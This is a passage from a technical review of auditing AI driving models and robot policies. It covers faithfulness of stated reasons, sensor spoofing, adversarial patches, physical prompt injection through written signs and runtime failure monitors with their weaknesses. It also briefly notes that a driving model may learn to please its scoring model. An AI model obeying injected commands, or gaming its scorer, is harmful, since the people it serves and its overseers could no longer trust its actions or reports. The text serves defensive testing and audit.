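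- the images and the description;
- the description and the justification;
- the justification and the decision;
- the decision and the path;
- the justification and the path.

The main part of the reward is

−ADE + Σ λ log c,

where ADE is the average distance from the human driver's path and λ sets the weight of each pair. With λ = 1, a pair with a c of 0.9 costs about 0.1, while a pair with a c of 0.1 costs 2.3. The model therefore gains most by removing clear contradictions.

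The researchers trained the model on scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. All five pairs were consistent in 61.4% of outputs, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for path accuracy. The average path error rose from 4.17 to 4.32 metres, or 3.7%. On unseen American scenes it rose by 3.0%. The paper's text gives the increase as about 5%, which is higher than its tables imply. Part of the gain in consistency didn't require Pinocchio. With a simpler reward, in which a general model compared each reason with a reference answer, 57.5% of outputs were consistent and the path error was 4.28 metres.

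Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, labelled Pinocchio's training data and also scored the final outputs, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini scores highly. In a check on 100 examples, Gemini agreed with most human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. The evidence that faithful training helps with rare dangers is thin. In 66 scenes with artificial hazards such as fires and falling cyclists, the Pinocchio-trained model responded correctly in both its reasoning and its path 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo-1.5, but this was a difference of about five scenes to three.

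Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can write perfectly consistent reasoning and still compute its path some other way. Showing that the path depends on the reasoning would require the editing test. Their formal definition of faithfulness is too strict because it requires the path to depend only on the written decision. "Turn right" doesn't specify where the road is, so any usable model must also use the images.

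*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) starts with the training data instead. It takes each example path from a rule-based planner and derives the reason from the planner's record of constraints, safety checks and scores. These reasons are faithful to the rule-based planner, but a network that learns to imitate both the paths and the reasons may still produce them separately, so it needs the same tests.

### What an auditor can use a written reason for

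A written reason can be evidence of what a model detected. If the text mentions a pedestrian when auditors add one to the scene, and no longer does when they remove the pedestrian, the part of the model that generates text has information about the pedestrian. This doesn't show that the car braked because of the pedestrian, or that an object missing from the text had no influence.

Stated reasons are also a good source of hypotheses. When Theodoridis and colleagues inserted stationary cars, Alpamayo 1.5 described them as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 mostly wrote that it would keep its distance, as if the car ahead were moving. This suggests the models misjudged the car's motion, which an auditor could test with a probe or by giving the models clearer evidence that the car is parked. In the pedestrian scenes, the reasons were mostly right but the paths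 weren't, so an auditor could start by checking the link between the language part and the action expert.

A mismatch between reason and path is worth investigating, provided the measure can handle bends and temporary nudges. A match proves little on its own, as AutoVLA shows. An auditor needs two results from the same version of the model before citing a reason, including one found in a vehicle's logs, as the cause of an action. Editing the reason should change the path in the stated direction by more than a paraphrase does, and removing the named object should change the path by more than the noise floor.

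The auditor should also confirm that the text was specific to the scene and that the model produced it before the path. In tests by Theodoridis and colleagues, AutoVLA wrote the same generic reasoning for every scene. Alpamayo 2 Super can also label recorded clips with reasons, and by default it uses the path the car went on to take. If an investigator ran this tool on a recording of a crash, the explanation would be fitted to what the car did and would not be evidence of why it did so.

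## Testing against spoofed and disrupted sensors

The tests so far rely on sensor data that accurately records the scene, apart from the auditor's own edits. But an attacker can alter that data too. Sensor spoofing feeds a sensor false physical signals so that it reports something that isn't there or misses something that is. A cruder attack only disrupts the sensor, for example by dazzling a camera. Either attack can make even a policy with excellent visual grounding act wrongly, because its input is wrong.

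### How false signals enter a sensor

A sensor turns a physical quantity into numbers, usually without checking where that quantity came from. A camera records whatever light reaches its chip, so strong light can wash out the picture and a projector can add shapes to it. Electromagnetic interference can corrupt the image on its way from the chip to the processor, leaving coloured stripes or joining parts of two frames. Sound can disturb the motion sensor that some cameras use for stabilisation, so the camera corrects for movement that didn't happen and blurs a steady picture. Ultrasound or modulated laser light can make a microphone produce the same electrical signal as a voice, so the speech software transcribes a command that nobody heard.

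Lidar measures how long a laser pulse takes to return. False pulses can look like reflections from an object that isn't there, or hide the reflections from a real one. A satellite-positioning receiver works out its position from the timing of radio signals, so forged signals can make that position wrong.

A working camera records printed patches and misleading signs accurately, and the error arises later, when a neural network interprets the image. An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to disturb such a network. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, separates misleading signs from corrupted sensor signals but counts patches among the sensor attacks. For an auditor, patches belong with the signs, because a hardware check would find nothing wrong in either case.

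### A false vehicle on its way to the brakes

The harm a false signal does depends on how the rest of the system handles it. *SoK*, a survey by Zhang and colleagues of 121 papers on vehicle sensor attacks, traces this with error-propagation graphs. The nodes are attacks, errors in particular modules, and physical consequences such as braking. Each link has a condition that must hold before the error can pass. Two experts drew every graph separately and then resolved their differences.

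In the earlier example of a false vehicle in the lidar data, the car brakes only under these conditions:

1. The lidar detector must take the false points for a vehicle.
2. Sensor fusion, which combines the lidar and camera detections, must accept the vehicle although the camera shows none. This happens only if the lidar outweighs the camera.
3. The false vehicle must move and appear in enough frames for the tracker to treat it as one continuing object.
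4. The prediction module needs a steady track. The tracker can supply one by bridging frames in which the false vehicle was missing.
5. The false vehicle, or its predicted path, must come close to the moving car before the planner brakes hard.

A false vehicle directly in front of the car would bypass the tracking and prediction steps, but false objects within about five metres are difficult to create against modern lidar. It is therefore more feasible to create a false vehicle farther away, even though the attack must then go through those steps.

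Suppose the detector accepts a false vehicle in 80% of trials, fusion keeps it in 30% of those, the tracker forms a steady track in half of the remainder, and the predicted path crosses the car's in 40% of the cases still left. The car then brakes in

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.048,

or about 5% of trials. A study that tested only the detector would report a success rate of 80%. These numbers are invented, and the graph itself contains no probabilities, only ratings such as low, medium and high. An auditor has to measure each step on the actual vehicle. Later modules can also make an error worse, since a tracker may turn a flickering detection into a steady object, so a low success rate against the detector doesn't prove that the car is safe.

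Zhang and colleagues exclude end-to-end driving models and systems built on foundation models because their graph requires modules with readable outputs. In an end-to-end model, false lidar points could change the path without any part of the network listing a false vehicle. An auditor can still add a simulated false signal to recorded sensor data and check whether the trajectory shifts by more than the noise floor. With access to the weights, the auditor could then use activation patching to find where the signal has its effect.

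### Eight sensor attacks on four robot policies

Robot policies such as π0 have no tracker or planner that could filter out an error. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues therefore measured how sensor attacks affected the whole task. They simulated six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, based on recorded or published effects, and ran four vision-language-action models on LIBERO's four task suites. They then carried out the attacks on a real robot arm that had two cameras and a microphone and had to pick up and place a block.

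The first number in each table cell is the percentage success rate in simulation, averaged over the four suites. The camera attacks are at their strongest setting. The second number is how many of ten trials succeeded on the real arm.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77; 5 | 97; 8 | 94; 10 | 86; 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0; 0 | 48; 0 | 53; 0 | 61; 0 |
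| Light projection | 39; 0 | 93; 1 | 91; 1 | 84; 0 |
| Electromagnetic colour stripes | 46; 0 | 96; 0 | 93; 6 | 84; 0 |
| Electromagnetic image truncation | 2; 0 | 66; 0 | 76; 0 | 76; 0 |
| Laser colour stripes | 6; 0 | 83; 0 | 76; 3 | 78; 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0; 0 | 45; 0 | 61; 1 | 68; 0 |
| Voice command blocked | 0; 0 | 62; 7 | 18; 0 | 38; 3 |
| False voice command added | 47; 3 | 2; 0 | 78; 9 | 86; 9 |

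Lu and colleagues' simulation matched the real arm closely for voice attacks but not for most camera attacks, though they conclude that the two agree closely. Under light projection, π0 succeeded in 91% of simulated rollouts but in only one of ten trials on the arm. Ten trials are few, but a policy with a true success rate of 91% would almost never do so badly. The physical attacks may have been stronger than the simulated ones, and the real-arm policies may have been more fragile because the team fine-tuned them on only an hour of demonstrations. An auditor who relied on the simulation would have greatly underestimated the effect of light projection.

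A high success rate under attack can also come from a shortcut. With the voice command blocked, which amounts to the empty-instruction test, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 97.6% of rollouts on the Object suite but only 10.2% on the Goal suite. Lu and colleagues suggest that π0 and π0-FAST may withstand camera attacks partly because they have memorised which movements go with which scenes. An auditor should therefore run the moved-target test before calling a policy robust.

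The success rate doesn't distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones. The false voice command was for the robot to ignore its instruction and stay still, so an arm that obeyed simply stopped. On the real arm, the attacks also caused dropped objects, collisions, wrong grasps and erratic movement. A safety audit should count these outcomes separately.

As a defence, the team retrained each policy on data that was 30% attacked images. The table shows success under medium-strength camera attacks, averaged over the six attacks and four suites.

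| Policy | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 28% | 51% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 87% | 96% |
| π0 | 89% | 92% |
| π0-FAST | 82% | 84% |

The largest gain was on the Object suite, where OpenVLA's success under ultrasound blur rose from 0% to 66.6%. Without an attack, no policy's average fell by more than three points. However, the retrained policies were tested only in simulation, against the same six kinds of attack they had trained on. The results don't show how they would handle a new kind of attack, or whether the retraining would help on the real arm, where the attacks did far more damage.

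### Lidar errors in a vehicle's estimated position

False lidar signals can also mislead a vehicle about where it is. Many self-driving systems estimate their position by matching each lidar scan with a map or with earlier scans. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used localisation programs on a ground robot as it moved outdoors past an attack device. Hiding real lidar points caused position errors of 8.4, 6.1 and 4.2 metres across the three programs, while adding false points caused errors of 4.8, 4.1 and 2.8 metres. The paper's headline figure of more than 4.2 metres for all three programs therefore applies only to hidden points.

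According to figures the team cites, a car touches the lane line after drifting only 0.29 metres on a local road or 0.74 metres on a highway. But the study measured errors in the robot's estimated position, so it doesn't show how far a car would leave its lane. The robot located itself using only lidar, with a range capped at 50 metres. A car with other position sensors might have rejected the false estimate.

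The effect of an attack depended heavily on the surroundings. Among buildings, lidar points in every direction help to fix the position, so the unaffected points can compensate for those under attack. In open areas, most of the useful points may lie in one direction. In simulations with one of the programs, false points caused an average error of about 0.6 metres in the least vulnerable places and 16.7 metres in the most vulnerable. An operator can use the team's vulnerability score to find the parts of a planned route where lidar alone is not enough.

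False points did more damage than hidden ones in the simulations but less on the real robot, because the device could add false points to only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers.

Places with many landmarks gave less protection than the first study suggested. The follow-up, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), made the false points move over time. In simulated drives through such places, this caused errors of at least three metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall. With real recordings made indoors, the success rate was close to 100% for all three localisation programs. Each rate came from 100 runs of the software on the same recorded data with different random seeds, not from 100 separate physical attacks. Two of the three programs combined lidar with inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own motion. The 2025 study had suggested that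 combination as a possible countermeasure.

### Printed patches and visible text

A patch can disrupt a robot without anyone tampering with its sensor signals. In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) computed patches that draw the attention of a policy's action tokens away from the gripper and the target. In LIBERO, OpenVLA's failure rate rose from 23.2% without a patch to 49.5% with a random one and 100% with a computed one. About a third of the total increase came from the presence of a patch, regardless of its pattern.

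On a real robot arm, the success rate across five tasks fell from 71.6% to 23.0% with the computed patch. The 2,000 real-arm trials included no random patch, so it isn't clear how much of this drop was due to the computed pattern.

Yin and Zhang's defence fine-tunes only the visual encoder. A frozen copy of the policy receives clean images, while the copy being trained receives the same images with a patch added and learns to attend to the same places. This raised the success rate on a real robot arm with the patch present to 67.4%. In simulation, the failure rate was 25.9% even when the researchers recomputed the patch with full access to the defended model. Without the attention-matching part of the training, the failure rate was 87.5%.

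The defence makes the policy harder to mislead but doesn't warn anyone that a patch is present. The researchers didn't measure how the fine-tuned policy performs on the real arm without a patch, although in simulation fine-tuning hardly changed its failure rate when no patch was present.

An earlier defence, trained against a different type of patch, cut the failure rate with that type from 100% to 66.8%, but 96.6% of rollouts with the new patch still failed. This is also a reason for caution about the retraining in *Phantom Menace*. An auditor should test any defence on at least one type of attack that its developers didn't use in training.

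In physical prompt injection, an attacker puts a written command on a sign or poster, and the model treats it as an instruction even though it didn't come from the user. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on answering questions, planning and navigation. The attack succeeded in 70% to 98% of cases in simulation, and in more than 80% on a ground vehicle with a camera, despite changes in distance, lighting and viewing angle. The attacker didn't need to know the user's request.

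These rates come from general vision-language models and may not carry over to VLAs. A VLA that often ignores its own instruction might also ignore a sign, but that wouldn't make it safer. To test a VLA, an auditor can put a harmless command such as "stop" in view, repeat the run with unrelated words on a sign of the same size, and compare the movements. Because a car should obey a genuine stop sign, Liu and colleagues argue that filtering out malicious wording isn't enough and that the system also needs rules about which sources may change its task.

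### Checks that can reveal an attack

No single check covers all these attacks. The table shows what an auditor can expect from four kinds.

| Check | Can reveal | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between sensors | False signals that affect one sensor | Patches and signs; attacks that mislead both sensors |
| Consistency over time | Objects or positions that jump | Plausible movement; slow drift; fixed patches and signs |
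| Signal-level detector | The type of interference it was built to measure | Other interference; patches and signs |
| Activations or attention | Patches that hold the model's attention | Realistic false objects or commands that produce ordinary activations |

To test agreement between sensors, the auditor replays recorded drives with a simulated false signal in one sensor and checks whether the system notices the conflict. D-SLAMSpoof includes such a check for position. It compares the lidar-based estimate with a separate estimate from inertial sensors:

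D = w₁ × direction error + w₂ × speed error.

If D exceeds a threshold, the vehicle discards the lidar estimate and relies on the inertial one until the attack ends. This works better than combining the two sensors in one estimate, because the inertial estimate stays free of the false lidar data. In simulation, the check detected 97% of the attacks (recall), and 96% of its alarms were genuine (precision).

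A precision of 0.96 means that 96% of the alarms in the test were genuine. It doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal moments that trigger an alarm, because precision also depends on how common attacks are. If half the test moments were under attack, the false-alarm rate would be about 4%. But if only one moment in 10,000 on the road were under attack, the same detector would produce about 400 false alarms for every genuine one. An auditor should therefore ask for the number of false alarms per hour of ordinary driving, including on slippery roads, where wheel slip may throw off the reference estimate.

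The weights and threshold also need tuning, which Nagata and colleagues describe as difficult on an unknown route. A position error that grows slowly could stay below the threshold. The reference sensor is not always trustworthy either. Sound and electromagnetic interference can disturb inertial sensors, and Zhang and colleagues' survey includes physical objects that both camera and lidar fail to detect.

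Consistency checks over time look for changes that real objects couldn't make, such as a car appearing in the middle of an empty road. Existing lidar checks of this kind protect object detection, so they might not reveal a false estimate of the vehicle's own position. Localisation programs already reject points that jump too far between scans, but the moving false points in *D-SLAMSpoof* stayed within that limit. The auditor should insert some false objects that appear suddenly and others that approach plausibly, and report the detection rate for each. The auditor should also run the checks on ordinary recordings to measure false alarms, because a real car can appear suddenly from behind a lorry.

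Signal-level detectors examine the sensor's raw output before any network interprets it. Many cameras keep some pixels covered to measure their own background noise. Light can't reach these pixels, so their values should barely change, but electromagnetic interference affects them along with the rest of the image. The detector in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm when these pixels' values vary too much.

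On four image sensors, the equal error rate was between 0.9% and 4.2% per frame. This is the rate at the threshold where missed attacks and false alarms are equally frequent. For the sensor with a rate of 2.7%, a camera taking 30 frames per second would produce nearly one false alarm a second. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to

0.027³ × 30 × 3,600 ≈ 2 per hour,

if errors in successive frames were independent. The researchers use the same assumption to calculate that an attack has almost no chance of escaping detection for 30 frames in a row. That is too optimistic, because an attack too weak to trigger the alarm in one frame will probably be too weak in the next.

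The team tested the detector in a laboratory. Most commercial cameras don't give users access to their shielded pixels, so the team covered ordinary pixels to imitate them. The detector could reveal at most two of the six camera attacks in *Phantom Menace*, the electromagnetic ones. Some newer lidars have a comparable protection: they vary the timing of their pulses or give them a signature, which makes false returns easier to reject.

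An auditor with access to the weights can also check for unusual attention or activations. In Yin and Zhang's examples, OpenVLA's attention settled on the patch at the first step and stayed there. A monitor could look for that pattern, but Yin and Zhang didn't test one, so they report no detection or false-alarm rate. Such a monitor would need a baseline from normal rollouts, since attention sinks also draw steady attention when nothing is wrong. Liu and colleagues add that internal features may change meaning between models and that an unusual activation doesn't necessarily lead to an unsafe action.

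### Attacks outside research

The clearest cases of spoofing outside research involve satellite positioning. Ships in the Black Sea reported false positions in 2017, and airline crews have since reported many more near conflict zones. Feeding false positions to a car or delivery robot that uses satellite positioning therefore tests it against a known hazard.

In the camera, microphone and lidar studies described here, researchers attacked their own equipment. Liu and colleagues counted 58 studies of attacks on robots and related systems up to August 2026, half of which involved perception or sensors. They caution that the number of papers doesn't measure how often attacks happen.

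A lack of reported incidents is also weak evidence that none have occurred, because a vehicle without the checks above would probably record a successful attack as a false detection or a positioning fault. To be able to tell attacks from ordinary errors later, the developer should keep the raw sensor data from around the time of each alarm, along with the output of every detector. These records may also help meet the cybersecurity duties described in a later section.

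## Warning of perception failures while the machine is running

Most perception failures involve no attacker, so a check for deliberate interference will miss them. A runtime monitor is a separate check that warns during operation when the policy's perception seems unreliable. But nearly all published monitors instead predict whether the task will fail, because a failed grasp is easier to label than a misperceived cup. Their alarms therefore don't show that perception was at fault.

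### Building a monitor

The engineer first chooses a signal to monitor. It can be a probe's output, a summary of the policy's attention, disagreement between actions, or the input's unfamiliarity, measured as the distance between the activations it produces and those from training. The monitor can measure disagreement by sampling several actions for one image or by comparing successive action chunks where they overlap. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines disagreement between overlapping chunks with the unfamiliarity of activations, so it needs no examples of failure.

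Many other monitors learn from both successful and failed rollouts. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called VLA-TuG, built for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. At each query, a small network with a memory of earlier steps takes in the policy's activations and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. The team used Gemini to mark when each failure first became apparent in videos of 3,180 rollouts. They left out the steps from that time onward when training the monitor. A monitor also trained on the aftermath may learn to recognise a dropped cup instead of the loose grip that came first.

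The engineer then sets a threshold and decides what the machine does when the score crosses it. Some monitors require several high scores in a row (three in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*).

### A probe that ranks steps well and warns too often

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (June 2026), Mahato and Ren tested a linear probe on a version of OpenVLA. They ran each of five LIBERO tasks 20 times per condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained the probe on these occluded episodes to recognise the last steps before a failure from layer 16 activations. They then applied it, without retraining, to episodes with camera jitter, in which the image was shifted horizontally or vertically.

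The probe's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen step from just before a failure higher than one from another time. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The probe reached 0.972 on failed occluded episodes and 0.689 on failed camera-jitter episodes. Disagreement between actions scored 0.496 under occlusion, no better than guessing.

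An alarm needs a threshold, which AUROC does not use. Mahato and Ren set theirs at the 95th percentile of scores on clean episodes, those with undisturbed images. The same probe then gave 3.32 separate warnings per clean episode, and the other five monitors they tried gave more.

This can happen even with a high AUROC because the threshold applies to single steps. If 5% of steps exceed it, a 300-step episode has 15 high scores, which may form several warnings. Steps just before a failure are also rare, so a small share of normal steps can outnumber them. The area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects this rarity, was only 0.062 under camera jitter. Roughly speaking, 6% of the steps the probe flagged came just before a failure, averaged over all thresholds.

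Some of the 3.32 warnings may have been justified, since the policy failed in 43 of the 100 clean episodes in the main run. But Mahato and Ren counted the warnings on the same episodes they had used to set the threshold. Their training and test episodes also began from identical arrangements of objects, so the probe would probably do worse on new arrangements.

### Whether the signal has to come from inside the network

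Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared how well several internal signals in π0.5 predicted failure on LIBERO. The strongest signal was the confidence of a probe trained to read the direction of movement from the action expert's activations. Summaries of attention also predicted failure, while probes for the gripper's state were weaker. A control with random labels showed that the direction probe's signal depended on real information about direction. They summarised each signal over a whole episode, so the result doesn't show how early a warning would come.

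An internal signal can also predict failure but add nothing to what is visible from outside the model. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained a probe on the end-to-end driving model VAD to predict when its planned path would lie more than two metres, on average, from the human driver's. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.868. A monitor that received only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal features did not clearly improve it. This error is defined partly by the planned path, which favours the second monitor. However, internal features also brought no clear gain for other failures, such as coming too close to other road users. An auditor without access to the model's weights may therefore be able to build an equally good monitor.

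*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether camera images improve a monitor that uses the robot's state and actions. In 1,248 new episodes with GR00T N1.7, an image-based signal raised the AUROC by 0.0035, less than the 0.02 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest useful gain. This doesn't show that vision is irrelevant, because the actions may already reflect what the policy saw, but it makes alarms from such monitors weak evidence about perception.

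### How many alarms are real

Suppose a robot fails in one episode out of 100, and its monitor detects 90% of failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of successful episodes. In 10,000 episodes there are 100 failures, of which the monitor detects 90. Of the 9,900 successes, it flags 495. The share of alarms that are real is

90 / (90 + 495) = 15%.

The general formula, for a failure rate p, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, is

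share of real alarms = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

The false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be real. Podolinsky and colleagues use the same formula to guarantee that at least 58% to 71% of VLA-TuG's alarms are real on familiar tasks, but that guarantee holds only at the failure rate in their data.

### Conformal calibration and its guarantee

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from successful rollouts that the monitor didn't train on. In the simplest version, the engineer records the highest score in each rollout and sorts these scores. With 99 rollouts and a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold is the 95th score from the bottom. If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the other 99. Five of those ranks are above the threshold, so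 the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

Scores may rise at certain moments even in successful rollouts, for example during a grasp. *FailureSpot* (2026) and several other monitors therefore use a threshold that changes over time. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, write it as

δₜ = μₜ + q,

where μₜ is the usual score at time t and q is a margin that the engineer finds from the calibration rollouts.

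The guarantee depends on the new rollout being equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Clutter or dim light can raise the scores of rollouts that would still succeed, so that more than 5% of them cross the threshold. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for 5% false alarms but measured 26.5% on held-out tasks. The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets, so the false-alarm rate from one unlucky set can exceed the target even if conditions haven't changed. In 14 experiments by Podolinsky and colleagues, a standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of cases on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on new ones.

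Standard calibration also doesn't guarantee a limit on missed failures. VLA-TuG uses Learn then Test, which looks for a threshold that meets both a false-alarm target and an early-detection target with 90% confidence. It returns no threshold if none qualifies, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments. In the rest, both targets held on familiar tasks, and the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of cases on new tasks. These figures overstate the method's performance because they leave out the hardest cases, and the targets were loose, mostly allowing 15% to 50% false alarms.

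Rajaprakash and colleagues added rollouts with altered scenes and reworded instructions to both training and calibration. On a real arm running π0, the F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But most rollouts in that test failed, so a monitor that flagged every one would have scored 0.73. With π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging everything. An auditor should therefore compare a monitor's score with that of flagging everything, and measure false alarms separately for each condition in the operational design domain.

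### Detecting a failure and predicting it

An alarm can detect a failure after it happens, such as when a robot has dropped a cup, or predict it early enough to leave time to act. Common scores often mix the two. In many tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds but continues until a time limit if it fails. A timer that sounds an alarm after the usual length of a successful run will therefore catch nearly every failure without using any sensor.

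Li and colleagues tested such a clock on the published evaluation of FIPER, a detector that combines how unfamiliar the images are with uncertainty about the action. On the PushT task, the clock's balanced accuracy was 0.971 and FIPER's was 0.712. In a separate experiment with GR00T N1.7, ending episodes at success instead of after a fixed time raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965.

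To remove this advantage, an auditor can pick a fixed moment and compare only the rollouts still running then. The clock then gives them all the same value, so it scores exactly 0.5. On PushT, FIPER was no better than chance at any moment tested, although it beat chance a quarter of the way through two other tasks.

Another approach counts only alarms that come no later than the labelled failure time. Podolinsky and colleagues average the share of failures caught this way over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Raising alarms at random at the start of each rollout would score 20%. VLA-TuG scored 39% on skills missing from its training data, compared with 30% for SAFE-LSTM, an earlier probe-based detector. On new tasks with a real robot, the two scored 26% and 25%, so neither gave much early warning.

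### Warning times and computing times

In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) compared current detectors on π0.5 in eight simulated tasks. Their detector, also called ReAP, scores the current images and predicts how risky the scene will look after the proposed movement. The table gives detection and false-alarm rates calculated from the combined scores they report. The time of the first alarm is averaged over failed rollouts, with a missed failure counted as 100%. Computing time includes running the policy, which takes 67 milliseconds on its own.

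| Detector | Signal | Failures detected | False alarms | First alarm, share of rollout elapsed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | Current and predicted scene | 86% | 29% | 31% | 81 ms |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar images, uncertain actions | 85% | 22% | 49% | 225 ms |
| LogpZO | Unfamiliar input | 70% | 15% | 56% | 77 ms |
| SAFE-MLP | Probe on activations | 55% | 22% | 61% | 67 ms |
| RND | Unfamiliar input | 50% | 3% | 64% | 83 ms |
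| STAC | Disagreement between sampled actions | 75% | 64% | 35% | 224 ms |

ReAP ranks first on the team's main measure, which rewards early alarms. But its false-alarm rate is nearly twice the average target of 15%, probably because the team calibrated the thresholds for its two parts separately, and crossing either one sounds an alarm. If one episode in 100 failed, about 3% of ReAP's alarms would be real, compared with about 14% of RND's. RND would be the better choice where unnecessary stops are a serious problem.

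Sampling several actions more than triples the computing time, while a probe adds almost nothing because it uses activations the policy has already computed. VLA-TuG takes 0.12 milliseconds per step, compared with 54 milliseconds for GR00T N1.7.

In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on the internal vectors that three end-to-end driving models use for road users, the car's own plan and the map. With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal frames, the monitor warned of 73% of failures in UniAD, 71% in VAD and 50% in DriveTransformer, including collisions, red-light violations and departures from the route. The warnings came an average of 1.1, 1.2 and 0.7 seconds ahead, respectively, with misses counted as zero. That works out to 1.4 to 1.7 seconds for the failures it caught.

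The team chose these thresholds using the same routes it tested on. With thresholds fixed beforehand, a simpler monitor that looks for abrupt changes in the car's plans and controls did better on DriveTransformer, catching 60% of failures compared with 44%. *EvoEye* (2026) reports longer average warnings, 2.3 and 2.5 seconds in two driving scenarios, at a 5% false-alarm target. The two can't be ranked because EvoEye's averages leave out missed failures, while SRP's test doesn't count alarms raised more than two seconds early.

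A car travelling at speed v and braking at rate b needs a warning time of at least v / (2b) to stop before a stationary obstacle. With hard braking of 8 m/s², that is 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h, plus any delay in the brakes. SRP's warnings could therefore be early enough in a city but often too late on a motorway. Flagging 5% of normal frames also gives three minutes of false warnings per hour of normal driving, which is far too much for automatic braking.

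### What the machine does when the alarm sounds

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the response to an alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the state of simulated rollouts at regular points and restarted from each point with different responses, 128,340 times in all. They called a point recoverable if the robot succeeded from it at least half the time. When OpenVLA-OFT carried on, only 14 of 66 failed rollouts had any recoverable point, and the last such point typically came at step 44 of 220. A scripted recovery, which lowers and releases a held object and then retracts the arm, brought the total to 34 rollouts. Yet a monitor that counted the steps since the arm last moved appreciably gave its alarm at step 133 on average.

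They also calculated when stopping and restarting is worthwhile. A correct alarm avoids the rest of an attempt that would have failed, while a false one adds a reset and a second attempt. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful rollouts. The limit for the real monitor was 1.0%, and its actual rate was 7.3%. This calculation counts only time and resets. If a failure could injure someone, many more false alarms would be worth accepting.

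Stopping can be dangerous. When a self-driving car can't continue safely, its usual fallback is a minimal risk condition, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that this fallback assumes surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary or slow vehicle. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than before. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also warns that a fail-safe manoeuvre may cause a collision when other road users don't behave as expected.

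A robot arm that cuts power to its motors may drop its load, and one that freezes may keep a pan over a flame or a person pinned against a table. The scripted recovery therefore lowers the object first, but no script suits every case. Of 51 failed rollouts by a deliberately weakened version of OpenVLA-OFT, 50 had a recoverable point if the policy carried on, but only 43 did with the script.

A machine can also switch to another source of perception. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a vehicle that compares the outputs of several AI models and, while it slows down or pulls over, can fall back on a separate program that detects objects by geometry.

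*Dual Stress* (2026) tested an alarm together with the braking that followed it. Full braking from the moment of the alarm prevented 82 of 85 simulated collisions. The researchers had not yet run a control in which the car brakes just as hard when no alarm has sounded, so the timing of the alarm may have mattered less than the braking. An auditor should include that control and run the test with traffic behind the car or a load in the robot's gripper.

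## Reconstructing what a vehicle perceived before a crash

A runtime monitor that fails to prevent a crash may still leave records that help explain it. Investigators have to establish what the sensors recorded, what the software computed from those data and which output controlled the car, without being able to repeat the crash to check.

### The investigator's procedure

1. Secure the logs before the vehicle drives again or receives a software update. They should include raw sensor data, driver inputs, the exact software version and everything recorded after the impact.
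2. Put the sensor data, the vehicle's own object list and its planned path on one clock, with the impact at zero. At 20 metres per second, a timing error of a tenth of a second shifts the car by two metres.
3. Find the first moment each sensor could have registered the hazard.
4. Find the first moment the system represented the hazard, and the first moment it did so accurately enough to act.
5. Work out the last moment at which braking or steering could still have prevented the crash.
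6. Rerun the software on the recorded data. The unaltered rerun should reproduce what the car did. Then change one thing at a time.

If the hazard was in view for seconds before the system represented it, the investigator should examine detection. If the system represented it promptly but the plan didn't change, the fault probably lies in prediction or planning.

### Tempe, 2018: detected in time but not stably identified

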